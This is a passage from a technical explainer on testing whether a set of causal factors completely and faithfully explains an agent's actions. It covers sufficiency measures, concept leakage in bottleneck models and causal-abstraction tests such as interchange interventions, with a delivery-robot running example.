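Finding small δ-relevant sets is hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for thresholds from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a set of at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP, a complexity class they describe as beyond conventional computing. Sampling makes it easy to check any one set approximately, but there are too many sets to check. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a set of roughly the smallest size. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports fast algorithms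 for decision trees and some other restricted models, which find a set from which no single feature can be dropped, though a smaller set may exist. The difficulty matters less for concept factors than for pixels, because ten factors have only 1,024 subsets and a tester can try them all.

### Probabilities of sufficiency and necessity

Judea Pearl's definitions start from what would have happened if the factor had been different. In the notation of Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, x means that the factor is present and y that the action occurs, x′ and y′ mean that they don't, and a subscript marks an intervention:

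- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(y_x | x′, y′). Among cases where the factor and the action were both absent, it is the probability that the action would have occurred if the factor had been present.
- The probability of necessity is PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y). Among cases where both were present, it is the probability that the action would not have occurred without the factor.

For "signal red" and stopping, PS covers the cases where the signal was green and the robot drove on. Turning the signal red would have stopped it every time, so PS is 1. PN covers the cases where the signal was red and the robot stopped. In half of these there was also a pedestrian, so the robot would have stopped even on green, and PN is 1/2. On the busy street, PN falls to 1% while PS stays at 1. For the lamp, both are 0.

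The probability of sufficiency concerns occasions when the robot kept driving, so despite its name it doesn't answer the bystander's question. Tian and Pearl give the example of a policy maker who wants to know what an exposure would do to healthy people. The probability of necessity concerns events that happened, so epidemiologists and courts use it to attribute a disease to an exposure. For the robot, though, it is an average over all stops at red signals, which is too coarse for one stop. For a deterministic robot whose whole scene is known, the probability for a single stop is 1 if the road was clear and 0 if somebody was ahead.

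### What the asker knows and what must be left alone

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, make an explanation depend on the person who receives it. They describe that person's knowledge as a set of situations the person considers possible. A fact explains an event if it meets four conditions:

1. The event occurs in every situation the person considers possible.
2. In each of those situations where the fact holds, it is a sufficient cause of the event. Roughly, the fact brings the event about, and changing the fact would prevent the event under some permitted setting of the other variables.
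3. No smaller part of the fact meets the second condition.
4. The person considers it possible that the fact is true and possible that it is false.

Someone who hears the robot brake but can't see the street considers three situations possible, and "the signal was red" is an explanation for that person. It fails the fourth condition for a bystander who can see the signal. If the bystander doesn't know that the robot stops for red signals, an explanation can supply that rule, because Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include part of a causal model.

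Halpern and Pearl also discuss Peter Gärdenfors's measure of explanatory power, which is the probability of the event given the explanation, judged before anyone knew the event had occurred. Dividing it by the event's prior probability and taking the logarithm gives the pointwise information. Halpern and Pearl add the causal condition, which rules out the lamp.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) points out that a correct explanation can still mislead someone who acts on it. In its example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 produce savings of 40,000, which is enough to get the loan. But an applicant who hears that this income and deposit suffice might spend 20,000 of the savings, and the bank would then refuse the loan.

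Beckers distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency. Facts are weakly sufficient if setting them produces the outcome when every other variable follows its own equation. They are directly sufficient if the outcome occurs whatever values the other variables are set to, the same guarantee a sufficient reason provides. Strong sufficiency lies between the two, guaranteeing the outcome as long as no one intervenes on a specified list of variables. In the example, income and deposit are strongly sufficient as long as no one intervenes on the savings.

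The second robot from the previous section reads only the lamp, so a red signal is weakly but not directly sufficient for it to stop. Direct sufficiency therefore fits the question of what an agent responds to. Beckers proves that all three notions of sufficiency coincide if no input causes another, so methods that assume this can't distinguish them.

| Notion | What stays fixed | What varies | Over which distribution |
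|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise information | nothing; the factor's value only selects cases | whatever varies in those cases | recorded frequencies |
| Sufficient reason | the listed features, at their actual values | every other feature | none; all combinations must agree |
| δ-relevant set | the listed features, at their actual values | every other feature | independent fair coin tosses |
| Probability of sufficiency | the factor, set to present | background conditions | cases where factor and action were absent |
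| Halpern–Pearl explanation | the causal model and the cited facts | the situations the asker considers possible | none for a full explanation |
| Strong sufficiency | the cited facts; protected variables follow their equations | all remaining variables | none; all combinations must agree |

### When two factors each suffice

If the signal is red and a pedestrian is ahead, either would have stopped the robot, so neither was necessary. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

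Darwiche and Hirth describe a similar case, in which a college admits Greg, an applicant who passed the entrance exam, had applied before and had work experience. Passing the exam and meeting either of the other two conditions would have been enough, so the decision has two sufficient reasons. They reserve the word "because" for decisions with only one. When there are more, they join them all with "or" to form the complete reason, which for the robot is "red or pedestrian ahead". They would still accept the statement that the robot would have stopped even if nobody had been ahead, because the signal was red.

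According to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), necessary reasons can also be derived from the complete reason. In this example, the only necessary reason is "red or pedestrian ahead" as a whole, so both conditions would have had to change for the robot to drive on.

In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have been enough to start the fire. Each match counts as a cause, because it would have made the difference if the other had not been dropped. Each is also an explanation on its own. By the same reasoning, "red" and "pedestrian ahead" each explain the robot's stop. Halpern and Pearl don't allow explanations joined by "or", but they suggest adding a variable that is true in either case, such as "there was an arsonist". An engineer could likewise define a concept factor "way not clear".

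The complete reason seems to be the best of these answers, because someone who hears only "the signal was red" may expect the robot to move when the signal changes, but it won't while the pedestrian is there.

### When the action is partly random

The robot that does the opposite of what its rule requires 10% of the time has no sufficient reasons, because even the whole observation doesn't guarantee its action. A probabilistic threshold works better here because the robot stops with probability 0.9 when "red" is fixed.

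A deeper problem with the probability of necessity is that it can't be determined from the robot's action probabilities, even under interventions on the signal. On a clear road this robot stops 90% of the time on red and 10% of the time on green. When it has stopped on red, the probability of necessity is the probability that it would have driven on if the signal had been green. If the presence or absence of a fault is settled before the robot looks at the signal, then the stop shows that there was no fault, and the robot would certainly have driven on. If the robot instead draws a fresh random number for each signal it might see, it would have driven on with probability 0.9. Both robots have the same action probabilities under every intervention on the signal.

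Tian and Pearl show how far such probabilities can narrow the answer. If the signal's setting is unrelated to how the robot would respond to it, then

[P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y′|x′)] / P(y|x),

with 0 in place of the left side if it is negative. For this robot, PN lies between 0.89 and 1. More trials can't narrow the range, although in a simulator an engineer could replay the same random draw with a different signal. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens bounds of this kind by using partial knowledge of the causal structure.

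Some random actions have no explanation in Halpern and Pearl's sense. Suppose the reliable robot's brakes jam 10% of the time, for reasons outside the causal model. When they jam on a clear road with a green signal, no named factor caused the stop. "Red" also becomes only a partial explanation of stops in general, with a "goodness" of 0.9, because 10% of the time a jam would have stopped the robot anyway. Adding a "brakes jammed" variable would provide the missing explanation. Halpern and Pearl compare this to naming a cluster of symptoms in medicine. But if nothing in the robot's observation indicates a jam, the new variable can't be a concept factor.

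### Why stop and not slow down?

People often want to know why an agent took one action instead of a particular alternative. Suppose a newer robot stops for a red signal or a pedestrian if the road is dry, but only slows down if the road is icy, to avoid skidding. It stops at a red signal on a dry road with no pedestrian. It stopped instead of driving on because the signal was red, and it stopped instead of slowing down because the road was dry.

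The only sufficient reason for this stop is "red and dry", which contains the answers to both questions but doesn't show which answer belongs to which question. Beckers defines a counterfactual explanation as a contrast of the form "dry rather than icy". With everything else the same, the actual value must be sufficient for the actual action, and the alternative value must be sufficient for a different action.

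Halpern and Pearl treat contrast as a change in the event to be explained. In one of their examples, heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May, and lightning starts one in June. The rain is a cause of the fire happening in June rather than May, but not of there being a fire. Similarly, the dry road is a cause of stopping but not of braking.

Pointwise information can also reflect the contrast if the calculation includes only situations in which the robot takes one of the two actions. If the road is icy half the time, independently of everything else, the newer robot stops in half of the situations where it either stops or slows down. "Dry" then gives 1 bit towards stopping, and "red" gives 0. Without the restriction, "red" gives 0.415 bits, which help explain why the robot braked at all. The binary definitions of PN and PS can't express a choice among three actions, but *Probabilities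 of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends them to more than two values.

### Explanations that cite results

People also explain actions by their purpose. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) generate such explanations for agents that play the strategy game StarCraft II. A person draws a graph of how the game's variables affect one another and which actions drive each effect. Regression estimates the strength of these effects while the agent trains. An explanation follows the graph from the action to the rewards.

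Madumal and colleagues call an explanation complete if it includes every variable along this chain. They also define a minimally complete explanation, because long chains would overwhelm people. It keeps only the action's immediate effect, the rewards and the variables just before the rewards. For example, their system explains that an agent built a supply depot instead of barracks to get more supply depots, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

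Completeness here refers to the action's consequences, but a complete factor set has to cover what determined the action. The robot that reads the signal, the robot that reads the lamp and a robot that stopped at random would all receive the same complete explanation, because stopping has the same results for each. The answer about barracks is closer to a concept factor, because it compares the one depot the agent has with the three at which, according to the model, it would have built barracks. But nobody intervened on the number of depots to check that the agent responds to it.

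Such explanations can still be useful. In a study with 120 participants, people who received them predicted the agent's actions better and were more satisfied than those who received baseline explanations, although the effect on trust was not statistically significant. They also resemble the explanations people give. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analysed 240 explanations of agents' behaviour written by 30 participants, and most referred to a future action that the current one makes possible, such as training soldiers in order to attack. The method in this follow-up paper adds a decision tree that represents the agent's policy, so its explanations depend more directly on how the agent chooses.

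### Choosing concepts for each case with an adversary

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, train a system to pick a small set of concepts for each individual input. It classifies images, but the same design could select the factors behind an agent's action. A pretrained network first turns the image into concept values. Three more networks then play a game. "Merlin" selects a few concepts that should help identify the correct label, "Morgana" selects a few that should mislead, and "Arthur" sees only one selection, without knowing whose it is. Arthur either predicts a label or abstains. The system has two scores:

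- Completeness is how often Arthur predicts the correct label from Merlin's selection.
- Soundness is how often Arthur either predicts the correct label or abstains when it sees Morgana's selection.

Morgana is meant to keep Merlin and Arthur from using a code. For example, Merlin could reveal the weather whenever the robot's right action is "stop" and the time of day whenever it is "go". Arthur could then infer the action from the choice of concept, although neither concept has anything to do with the action. Morgana could exploit this code by revealing the weather when the right action is "go".

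Turan and colleagues compared their concept-based system with an earlier version of the game that selects pixels. Their system could reveal 12 concepts for the artificial CLEVR-Hans images and 32 for the photographs in the other datasets. All scores are percentages.

| Dataset | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, concepts | Completeness, pixels | Soundness, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 98.92 | 100.00 | 96.59 | 99.99 |
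| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.89 | 100.00 | 97.61 | 99.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.32 | 99.99 | 15.27 | 96.31 |
| ImageNet-1k | 67.04 | 99.94 | 35.06 | 99.65 |
| COCOLogic | 75.42 | 97.87 | 42.57 | 97.70 |

High soundness means little without high completeness, because an Arthur that always abstained would be perfectly sound. The pixel version on CIFAR-100 comes close to always abstaining, with 96% soundness and 15% completeness.

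The theory behind the game connects the two scores to the precision of Merlin's selections, which is the probability that another input with the same selected concept values has the same label. This is like δ-relevance, with real data in place of coin tosses and the correct label in place of the model's output. For two labels, the guarantee is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s/B),

where ε_c and ε_s are the worst error rates for completeness and soundness in either class, and B measures how unequal the classes are. The factor r combines Morgana's skill relative to Merlin's with a measure of how unevenly features are spread between the classes. With equal classes, ε_c = 5% and ε_s = 1%, the guaranteed precision is 94% if r is 1, but only 78% if r is 20. The selected concepts then carry at least 0.67 or 0.23 bits about the label, out of 1 bit. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that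 r can't in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theory as motivation for their scores, not as something that their experiments measure.

Using the method to explain an agent would require replacing the correct label with the agent's action. Even then, the selected concepts wouldn't be a sufficient reason for what the whole system does. Arthur receives only the selected concepts, but Merlin chooses them based on all the concepts, so changing one that Merlin left out could change the selection and therefore Arthur's answer.

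## Ways a factor set can score well and still not explain

Two useless lists of factors score 100% for the delivery robot. The first contains only the whole camera image, which determines every action because the robot is deterministic. The second contains only "should stop", which an engineer computes by applying the robot's own rule to the image, so the factor just restates the action.

Interventions don't reveal the problem with either list. Fixing the whole observation leaves a tester nothing to change. If "should stop" is fixed instead, the tester can change the signal, the pedestrian and the lamp in any way consistent with that value, and the robot still does the same thing. Both lists are therefore causally sufficient. Requiring a minimal list would reduce the whole observation to the parts that affect the action, but it wouldn't rule out "should stop", which is already a single factor.

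A sufficiency test therefore needs to be paired with a separate test of interpretability. One option is to show the scene to people who know nothing about the robot and ask them for the factor's value. For "should stop", they would rely on their own idea of when a robot ought to stop. Suppose the robot has the fault that makes it ignore pedestrians. When a pedestrian is ahead at a green signal, people would answer "yes", but the factor computed from the robot's rule would be "no". The name therefore doesn't describe the factor.

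The factor "way not clear", meaning a red signal or a pedestrian ahead, has the same values as "should stop" for the reliable robot. It still passes the test because people can check it by looking at the street. But they learn less from it than from two separate factors, because it doesn't distinguish a red signal from a pedestrian.

### How a detector's score can carry a second factor

A factor with an honest name can have a similar problem. Suppose a detector for "signal is red" gives these outputs:

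| Signal | Pedestrian ahead | Detector output | Rounded | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | yes | 0.9 | yes | stop |
| red | no | 0.8 | yes | stop |
| green | yes | 0.2 | no | stop |
| green | no | 0.1 | no | go |

The detector's output, rounded to yes or no, is always right about the signal and explains 38% of the action entropy, the same share as the signal itself. Without rounding, its four values identify the four situations, so it explains 100%. The extra 62 percentage points are leakage, because they come from information about the pedestrian, which the detector's name doesn't mention.

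A bottleneck agent often learns its concept detectors and its policy together, by minimising λ times the concept error plus the error in the final output. If λ is small, the detectors can reduce the total error by encoding anything that helps with the output, whether or not it relates to the concepts.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

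I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c),

where c is the true concept labels, ĉ the detectors' outputs and y the target. If the target is the robot's action, someone who knows the signal still has 0.5 bits of uncertainty, and the detector's output removes all of it. The leakage is 0.5 bits.

When the detectors compute their outputs from the observation, this leakage can't exceed I(A;O|F), the information that the rest of the observation adds to the true factors. A complete list therefore has no leakage in this sense, but an incomplete one can leak exactly the information it lacks, in which case its score doesn't reveal that the list is incomplete.

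To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the labels and another on both the labels and the outputs, then subtract the second log loss from the first. They tested this on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts and five possible targets. Some input features determined the concepts, and others leaked into the detector outputs. As they moved features from the second group to the first, the estimate fell in nearly every configuration. This confirms that the estimate follows changes in leakage, but not that its value in bits is accurate.

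The result also depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, even though true leakage can't be negative. This can happen because the estimate is the difference between the losses of two imperfect decoders, as in conditional probing.

### Leakage between concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use two scores. The concepts-task leakage of concept i compares what the detector's output and the true label each reveal about the target:

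CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

For the leaky signal detector this is (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811, or 0.62. The interconcept leakage measures how much more two detectors' outputs reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

The signal and the pedestrian are independent, so the second term is 0. The signal detector's output has 2 bits of entropy, one of which is about the pedestrian. If the pedestrian detector is perfect, the score is 1/√(2 × 1), or 0.71.

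The measures can disagree. When the list contains both detectors, Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 0, because the two true labels already determine the action, but the signal detector's CTL is still 0.62. The zero is the relevant result for judging the explained share, because the leak hasn't inflated the whole list's score. The CTL matters to an engineer who wants to overwrite individual concepts. If a bottleneck agent gets its information about the pedestrian from the signal detector, changing the value of "pedestrian ahead" may have no effect.

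CTL can also miss leakage, because it subtracts what a detector fails to capture from what it leaks. Suppose the "signal" detector reports pedestrians instead. Its output provides 0.311 bits of information about the action, the same as the true signal, so its CTL is 0. The other measure gives 0.5 bits. Checking the detector's accuracy would expose this fault, since it would be right about the signal only half the time. CTL also tests concepts one at a time, so it can miss information that several detectors carry only in combination.

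Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores on a table of numbers (TabularToy) and two sets of images of simple shapes (dSprites and 3dshapes). Two of their 3dshapes models achieved 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the final classification. When the researchers replaced the concept detectors' outputs with the true concept labels, one model's classification accuracy stayed at 100%, but the other's fell to about 33% because its final stage relied on information that the true labels don't contain. That model had a lower λ, and the leakage scores correctly ranked it as leakier.

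Across six versions of the datasets, CTL correlated with the accuracy lost in such replacements at between 0.54 and 0.84. The lowest of these correlations was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.059). An earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, had a lower correlation than CTL in every case.

Parisini and colleagues also found more leakage in eight of nine comparisons when they removed about a third of the concepts. Leakage rose in seven of nine when they made the true relationship between the concepts and the target too complicated for the model's final stage, which could only compute a weighted sum.

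Some models give each concept a vector instead of a single score. Parisini and colleagues found that these vectors encoded the target in every setting they tried. They couldn't calculate CTL for the vectors because the bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions, so an estimate for a vector can't be compared with one for a yes/no label.

### When a machine's factor matches a person's concept

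The leakage measures take the concept labels as given, but people have different concepts. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that a machine's factors are interpretable only in relation to a particular person. "Intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. They call a match between the machine's factors and a person's concepts "alignment".

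Alignment requires disentanglement. A machine's factors are disentangled with respect to a set of real-world variables if, for each factor, fixing one particular variable ensures that forcing the others to new values doesn't change the factor.

Marconato and colleagues measure violations with a metric they credit to Suter and colleagues. The original version is computed by fixing one variable, taking the largest shift in the factor's average that forcing the other variables can cause, and averaging that shift over the fixed variable's values. For the leaky detector, fixing the signal at red gives an average output of 0.85. Forcing a pedestrian to be present or absent changes this to 0.9 or 0.8, a shift of 0.05, and the shift is the same on green. Fixing whether a pedestrian is present and forcing the signal instead gives a shift of 0.35. The shift is above zero whichever variable is fixed,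 so the detector is not disentangled.

The smaller shift, 0.05, accounts for all 0.5 bits of leakage, though an engineer who looked only at its size might dismiss it as noise.

Marconato and colleagues prove that concept leakage is a lack of disentanglement, and therefore of alignment. But a lack of alignment doesn't imply leakage, because a disentangled factor can still be unreadable. For example, if a factor depended only on the time of day but gave each hour an arbitrary code number, no one could read the time from it without the code.

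Human concepts needn't be independent either. Turning the signal red switches on the kerb lamp, so if a person uses both as concepts, the two will change together. Marconato and colleagues extend alignment to dependent concepts, including those that influence one another in arbitrary ways.

### What the checks cost

The simplest check for leakage is to round every detector's output and measure the explained share again. For the leaky detector, this reduces the share from 100% to 38%. Parisini and colleagues' results show how much a similar change reduces accuracy. They compared models that use graded concept scores with models that use yes/no values and train the detectors separately from the final stage. Each cell gives the accuracy with graded scores, then with yes/no values.

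| Dataset | Complete list | Some concepts missing | Final stage too simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 98.8%, 99.0% | 79.9%, 78.7% | 77.6%, 71.3% |
| dSprites | 93.5%, 94.4% | 68.2%, 70.1% | 98.3%, 92.8% |
| 3dshapes | 100%, 100% | 67.5%, 65.3% | 99.8%, 85.4% |

With a complete list of concepts, using yes/no values causes no loss. The large losses are in the last column, where the graded scores had made up for the final stage's limitations. Missing concepts made little difference, probably because these graded models had a high λ, which limits leakage. With a low λ, the loss could be much greater.

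Rounding a factor's value can remove information that the factor's name covers. In fog, a detector might output 0.4 for "probability that the signal is red" because it is unsure, and a cautious robot might stop at anything above 0.3. Rounding 0.4 to 0 would remove the information that made the robot stop.

Limiting a detector to yes/no answers can also remove too little information. Suppose the detector wrongly reports "red" whenever a pedestrian is ahead at a green signal. It is right about the signal in three situations out of four, but it explains 100% of the robot's actions because its mistakes reveal the pedestrian.

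Papers disagree on whether yes/no values can leak. Parisini and colleagues say they can't if the detectors are trained separately. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues as showing that yes/no values do leak, though less than graded ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) cites the same work for the claim that yes/no values leak more. A given detector's yes/no values can't leak more than its graded ones, because rounding can only discard information. The detector that mistakes green for red shows that some leakage can survive rounding, and separate training doesn't guarantee that a detector's mistakes are unrelated to the action.

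Using human labels in place of the detector's outputs removes both kinds of leakage. Training a new decoder on the labels gives the explained share for the true concepts. Giving the labels to the original decoder tests whether it relied on leaked information, as in the 3dshapes experiment.

If accuracy drops more in that second test than it would with a newly trained decoder, that is good evidence of leakage, but the absence of such a drop proves little. Suppose a decoder has learned to predict "go" only when the leaky detector's output is below 0.15. Given human labels of 1 for red and 0 for green, it predicts "stop" on red and "go" on green, which is right 75% of the time. A decoder trained on those labels can't do better than 75% either, so the comparison doesn't reveal the leakage.

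Human labels describe the street rather than what the robot perceived. If the robot mistakes a green signal for red in fog and stops, the detector's output explains the stop but the human label doesn't. Makonnen and colleagues' measure would count the difference as leakage, although "it took the signal for red" is a correct explanation. When detector outputs and human labels give different shares, someone has to look at the cases where they differ.

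### Does the agent compute with the factor?

A list can pass all these checks even if the agent never computes the factors on it. One robot's network might compute whether the signal is red and whether a pedestrian is ahead, then combine the two. Another might compare the scene with thousands of stored scenes and copy the action from the most similar one. If both always behave like the reliable robot, no intervention on the observation can distinguish them. The difference could matter on an unfamiliar street, and it matters for any claim about how the robot reached its decision.

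Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the search for understandable algorithms inside neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

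L is the detailed model, such as a network, and H is the simple one. The map τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The condition requires that intervening on L and translating the resulting state with τ gives the same state as translating the intervention with ω and running H under it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable of the simple model its own group of neurons.

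The standard test is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. For the delivery robot it would work as follows:

1. State the simple model: the network computes "signal red" and "pedestrian ahead", and the robot stops if either is true.
2. Choose the neurons that supposedly represent "signal red".
3. Run the network on a base scene with a green signal and a clear road. The robot drives on.
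4. Run it on a source scene and record the values of the chosen neurons.
5. Run the base scene again, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values and let the rest of the network continue from there.
6. Compare the action with the one that the simple model gives when "signal red" takes its value from the source scene.
7. Repeat for many pairs of scenes. The proportion of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy.

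Suppose the robot goes in the base scene, and we replace the values of the neurons chosen to represent the signal with their values from a source scene. If the source scene has a red signal and a clear road, the robot should now stop. A source scene with a green signal and a pedestrian is more revealing. The robot stops in that scene because of the pedestrian, so copying only the signal should leave the base action at "go". If the robot stops instead, the chosen neurons represent something like "should stop".

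Geiger and colleagues describe a small network for which the match is exact. It takes four binary inputs and determines whether two statements, "the first pair of inputs is equal" and "the second pair is equal", are both true or both false. Two neurons in its first layer represent the first statement, which is true when the two neurons' values are equal. Suppose the base input is 0, 0, 0, 0 and the source input is 1, 0, 1, 0. Both statements are true for the base and false for the source, so the network answers "yes" for both inputs. Copying the two neurons' values from source to base makes the first statement false and leaves the second true, so the answer changes to "no". Neither original run gave that answer, so it can't have come from copying an output.

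### With an unrestricted map, almost any algorithm fits

In larger networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons that also represent other things. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the neurons' values into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between runs, then convert the result back into neuron values. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, trains the map to make the network's outputs match the simple model's after each swap. The original version of the method uses a rotation as the map.

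Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, this test can match any algorithm to any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the neurons produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.
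- The network performs the task correctly.

The result probably holds because of the second and third assumptions. If a hidden state identifies the input, an unlimited map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can return a hidden state that produces the required output. The match then gives no evidence about how the network works, because the map does the computing. A powerful decoder creates a similar risk, since it can compute a factor that the network never computes.

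In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a task like the small network's above, with lists of four numbers as inputs. A complicated map reached an interchange accuracy above 80% even for untrained networks with random weights.

One experiment tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. A candidate algorithm for this task first determines the order in which the names recur, then picks the name. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned to them, though less accurately.

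One reply is to allow only simple maps. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned the algorithm. But networks may represent some variables non-linearly, and simple maps would miss them. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

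Another reply is to test whether the map works on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the non-linear map on names it hadn't been trained on, it failed, although the same kind of map had done well on test sentences with familiar names. This supports using more demanding tests. For the robot, we could train the map on some streets and test it on others.

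Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the problem to an older philosophical debate. Early theories held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's, and critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues favour judging a mapping by how well it generalises and predicts, which supports testing factor sets in the same way.

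### Linear maps can mislead too

Linear maps can also score well without explaining the model's behavior. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear map to find a rule that no competent language model follows: masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The map combines two unrelated directions in the network's internal state, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate between sentences whose subjects differ in gender therefore changes the verb.

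The same could happen with the kerb lamp. If the robot's network represents the lamp without using it, a map could connect that representation to whatever controls stopping. Using the map to swap "lamp on" into a scene would then stop the robot, even though switching on the real lamp does nothing. Intervening on the observation would expose this mistake, just as changing the subject's gender would expose the false rule about verbs.

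That check fails when the behaviour is real but the proposed mechanism isn't. The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one hypothesis is that it computes whether to carry a one. Changing the digits in the question can't test this, because any correct method of addition gives the same sums. If the hypothesis is right, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't find this carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

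The experimenters therefore deleted the two dimensions the map had found. The model's accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% when they deleted two random dimensions. The map's two dimensions seem barely necessary for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

In an earlier dispute over a narrower version of the problem, Makelov and colleagues called a swap an interpretability illusion if it works by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition. That objection applies less to the carry result, which rests on deleting the dimensions and finding that the model can still add.

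## What a complete causal factor set requires

The factors "signal red" and "pedestrian ahead" completely explain what the delivery robot does on its original street. A claim like this has to meet six conditions. Each condition below has an example that violates it but meets the other five.

1. **Prediction.** Someone who knows the factors can't predict the action any better by looking at the rest of the observation. Suppose hot weather sometimes stalls the robot's motor and also makes the camera image shimmer. In the recordings, a shimmering image makes a stop more likely even when the signal is green and the road is clear. The policy doesn't respond to the shimmer, so editing it out would change nothing. (Recording the policy's commands instead of the robot's movements would remove the problem.)
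2. **Intervention.** The action's probabilities stay the same when somebody changes the rest of the observation and holds the factors fixed. "Lamp on" and "pedestrian ahead" fail here, although they predict every recorded action.
3. **Range.** The claim states which situations it covers. If the robot also stops for roadworks barriers, "signal red" and "pedestrian ahead" are complete only for streets without roadworks, and the same claim with no range attached is false.
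4. **Memory.** The observation includes whatever the agent remembers. Suppose a robot on a street without pedestrians stops at red and waits one more step after the signal turns green. If the signal is red or green with equal probability at every step, the robot stops half the time on green, and nothing in the current image shows when. An engineer who left out the memory would conclude that "signal red" is complete and that the other 0.5 bits of action entropy are random. In fact "signal was red one step ago" explains all of them.
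5. **Noise.** The claim is about the action's probabilities, and the policy's randomness counts as noise. For the robot that flips 10% of its actions, "signal red" and "pedestrian ahead" are complete even though they explain only 47% of the action entropy. The claim that they determine each action would be false.
6. **Meaning.** Each factor is what its name says. Suppose a programming slip swaps the names of the two factors. The robot stops for either one, so the swapped list passes every other test. But when the robot stops for a pedestrian at a green signal, the explanation will be that the signal was red.

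### How much of the past to include

If a robot waits one step, the factor set must include one past signal. If it waits ten steps, the set must include either ten past signals or a single factor such as "steps since the last red". In general, two histories can share the same factor values if they lead to the same action probabilities.

In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues use a similar rule to summarise an agent's past. They merge histories that predict the same future and call each group a causal state. *Computational Mechanics* proves that you can work out the causal state from any other summary that predicts equally well, so no such summary can be coarser than the causal states.

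Causal states usually keep more information than an explanation needs, because they predict everything the agent will observe, not only its next action. The name is also misleading here, because the definition uses conditional probabilities rather than interventions. A history of kerb lamps would therefore serve as well as a history of signals.

### The information a list leaves out

The term I(A;O|F) in the decomposition of action entropy measures what the rest of the observation adds to the factors. It has a second form that shows when a list is complete. Let F(o) be the factor values for observation o, and suppose that nothing outside the observation affects the action. Among observations with factor values f, the average probability of action a is

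p(a|f) = Σ p(o|f) π(a|o),

where the sum covers the observations with F(o) = f. Because O determines F,

I(A;O|F) = H(A|F) − H(A|O)
= Σ_o p(o) Σ_a π(a|o) log₂ π(a|o) − Σ_f p(f) Σ_a p(a|f) log₂ p(a|f).

By the definition of the average, p(f)p(a|f) is the sum of p(o)π(a|o) over the observations with factor values f. Substituting this turns the last term into a sum over observations, Σ_o p(o) Σ_a π(a|o) log₂ p(a|F(o)), and so

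I(A;O|F) = Σ_o p(o) Σ_a π(a|o) log₂ [π(a|o) / p(a|F(o))].

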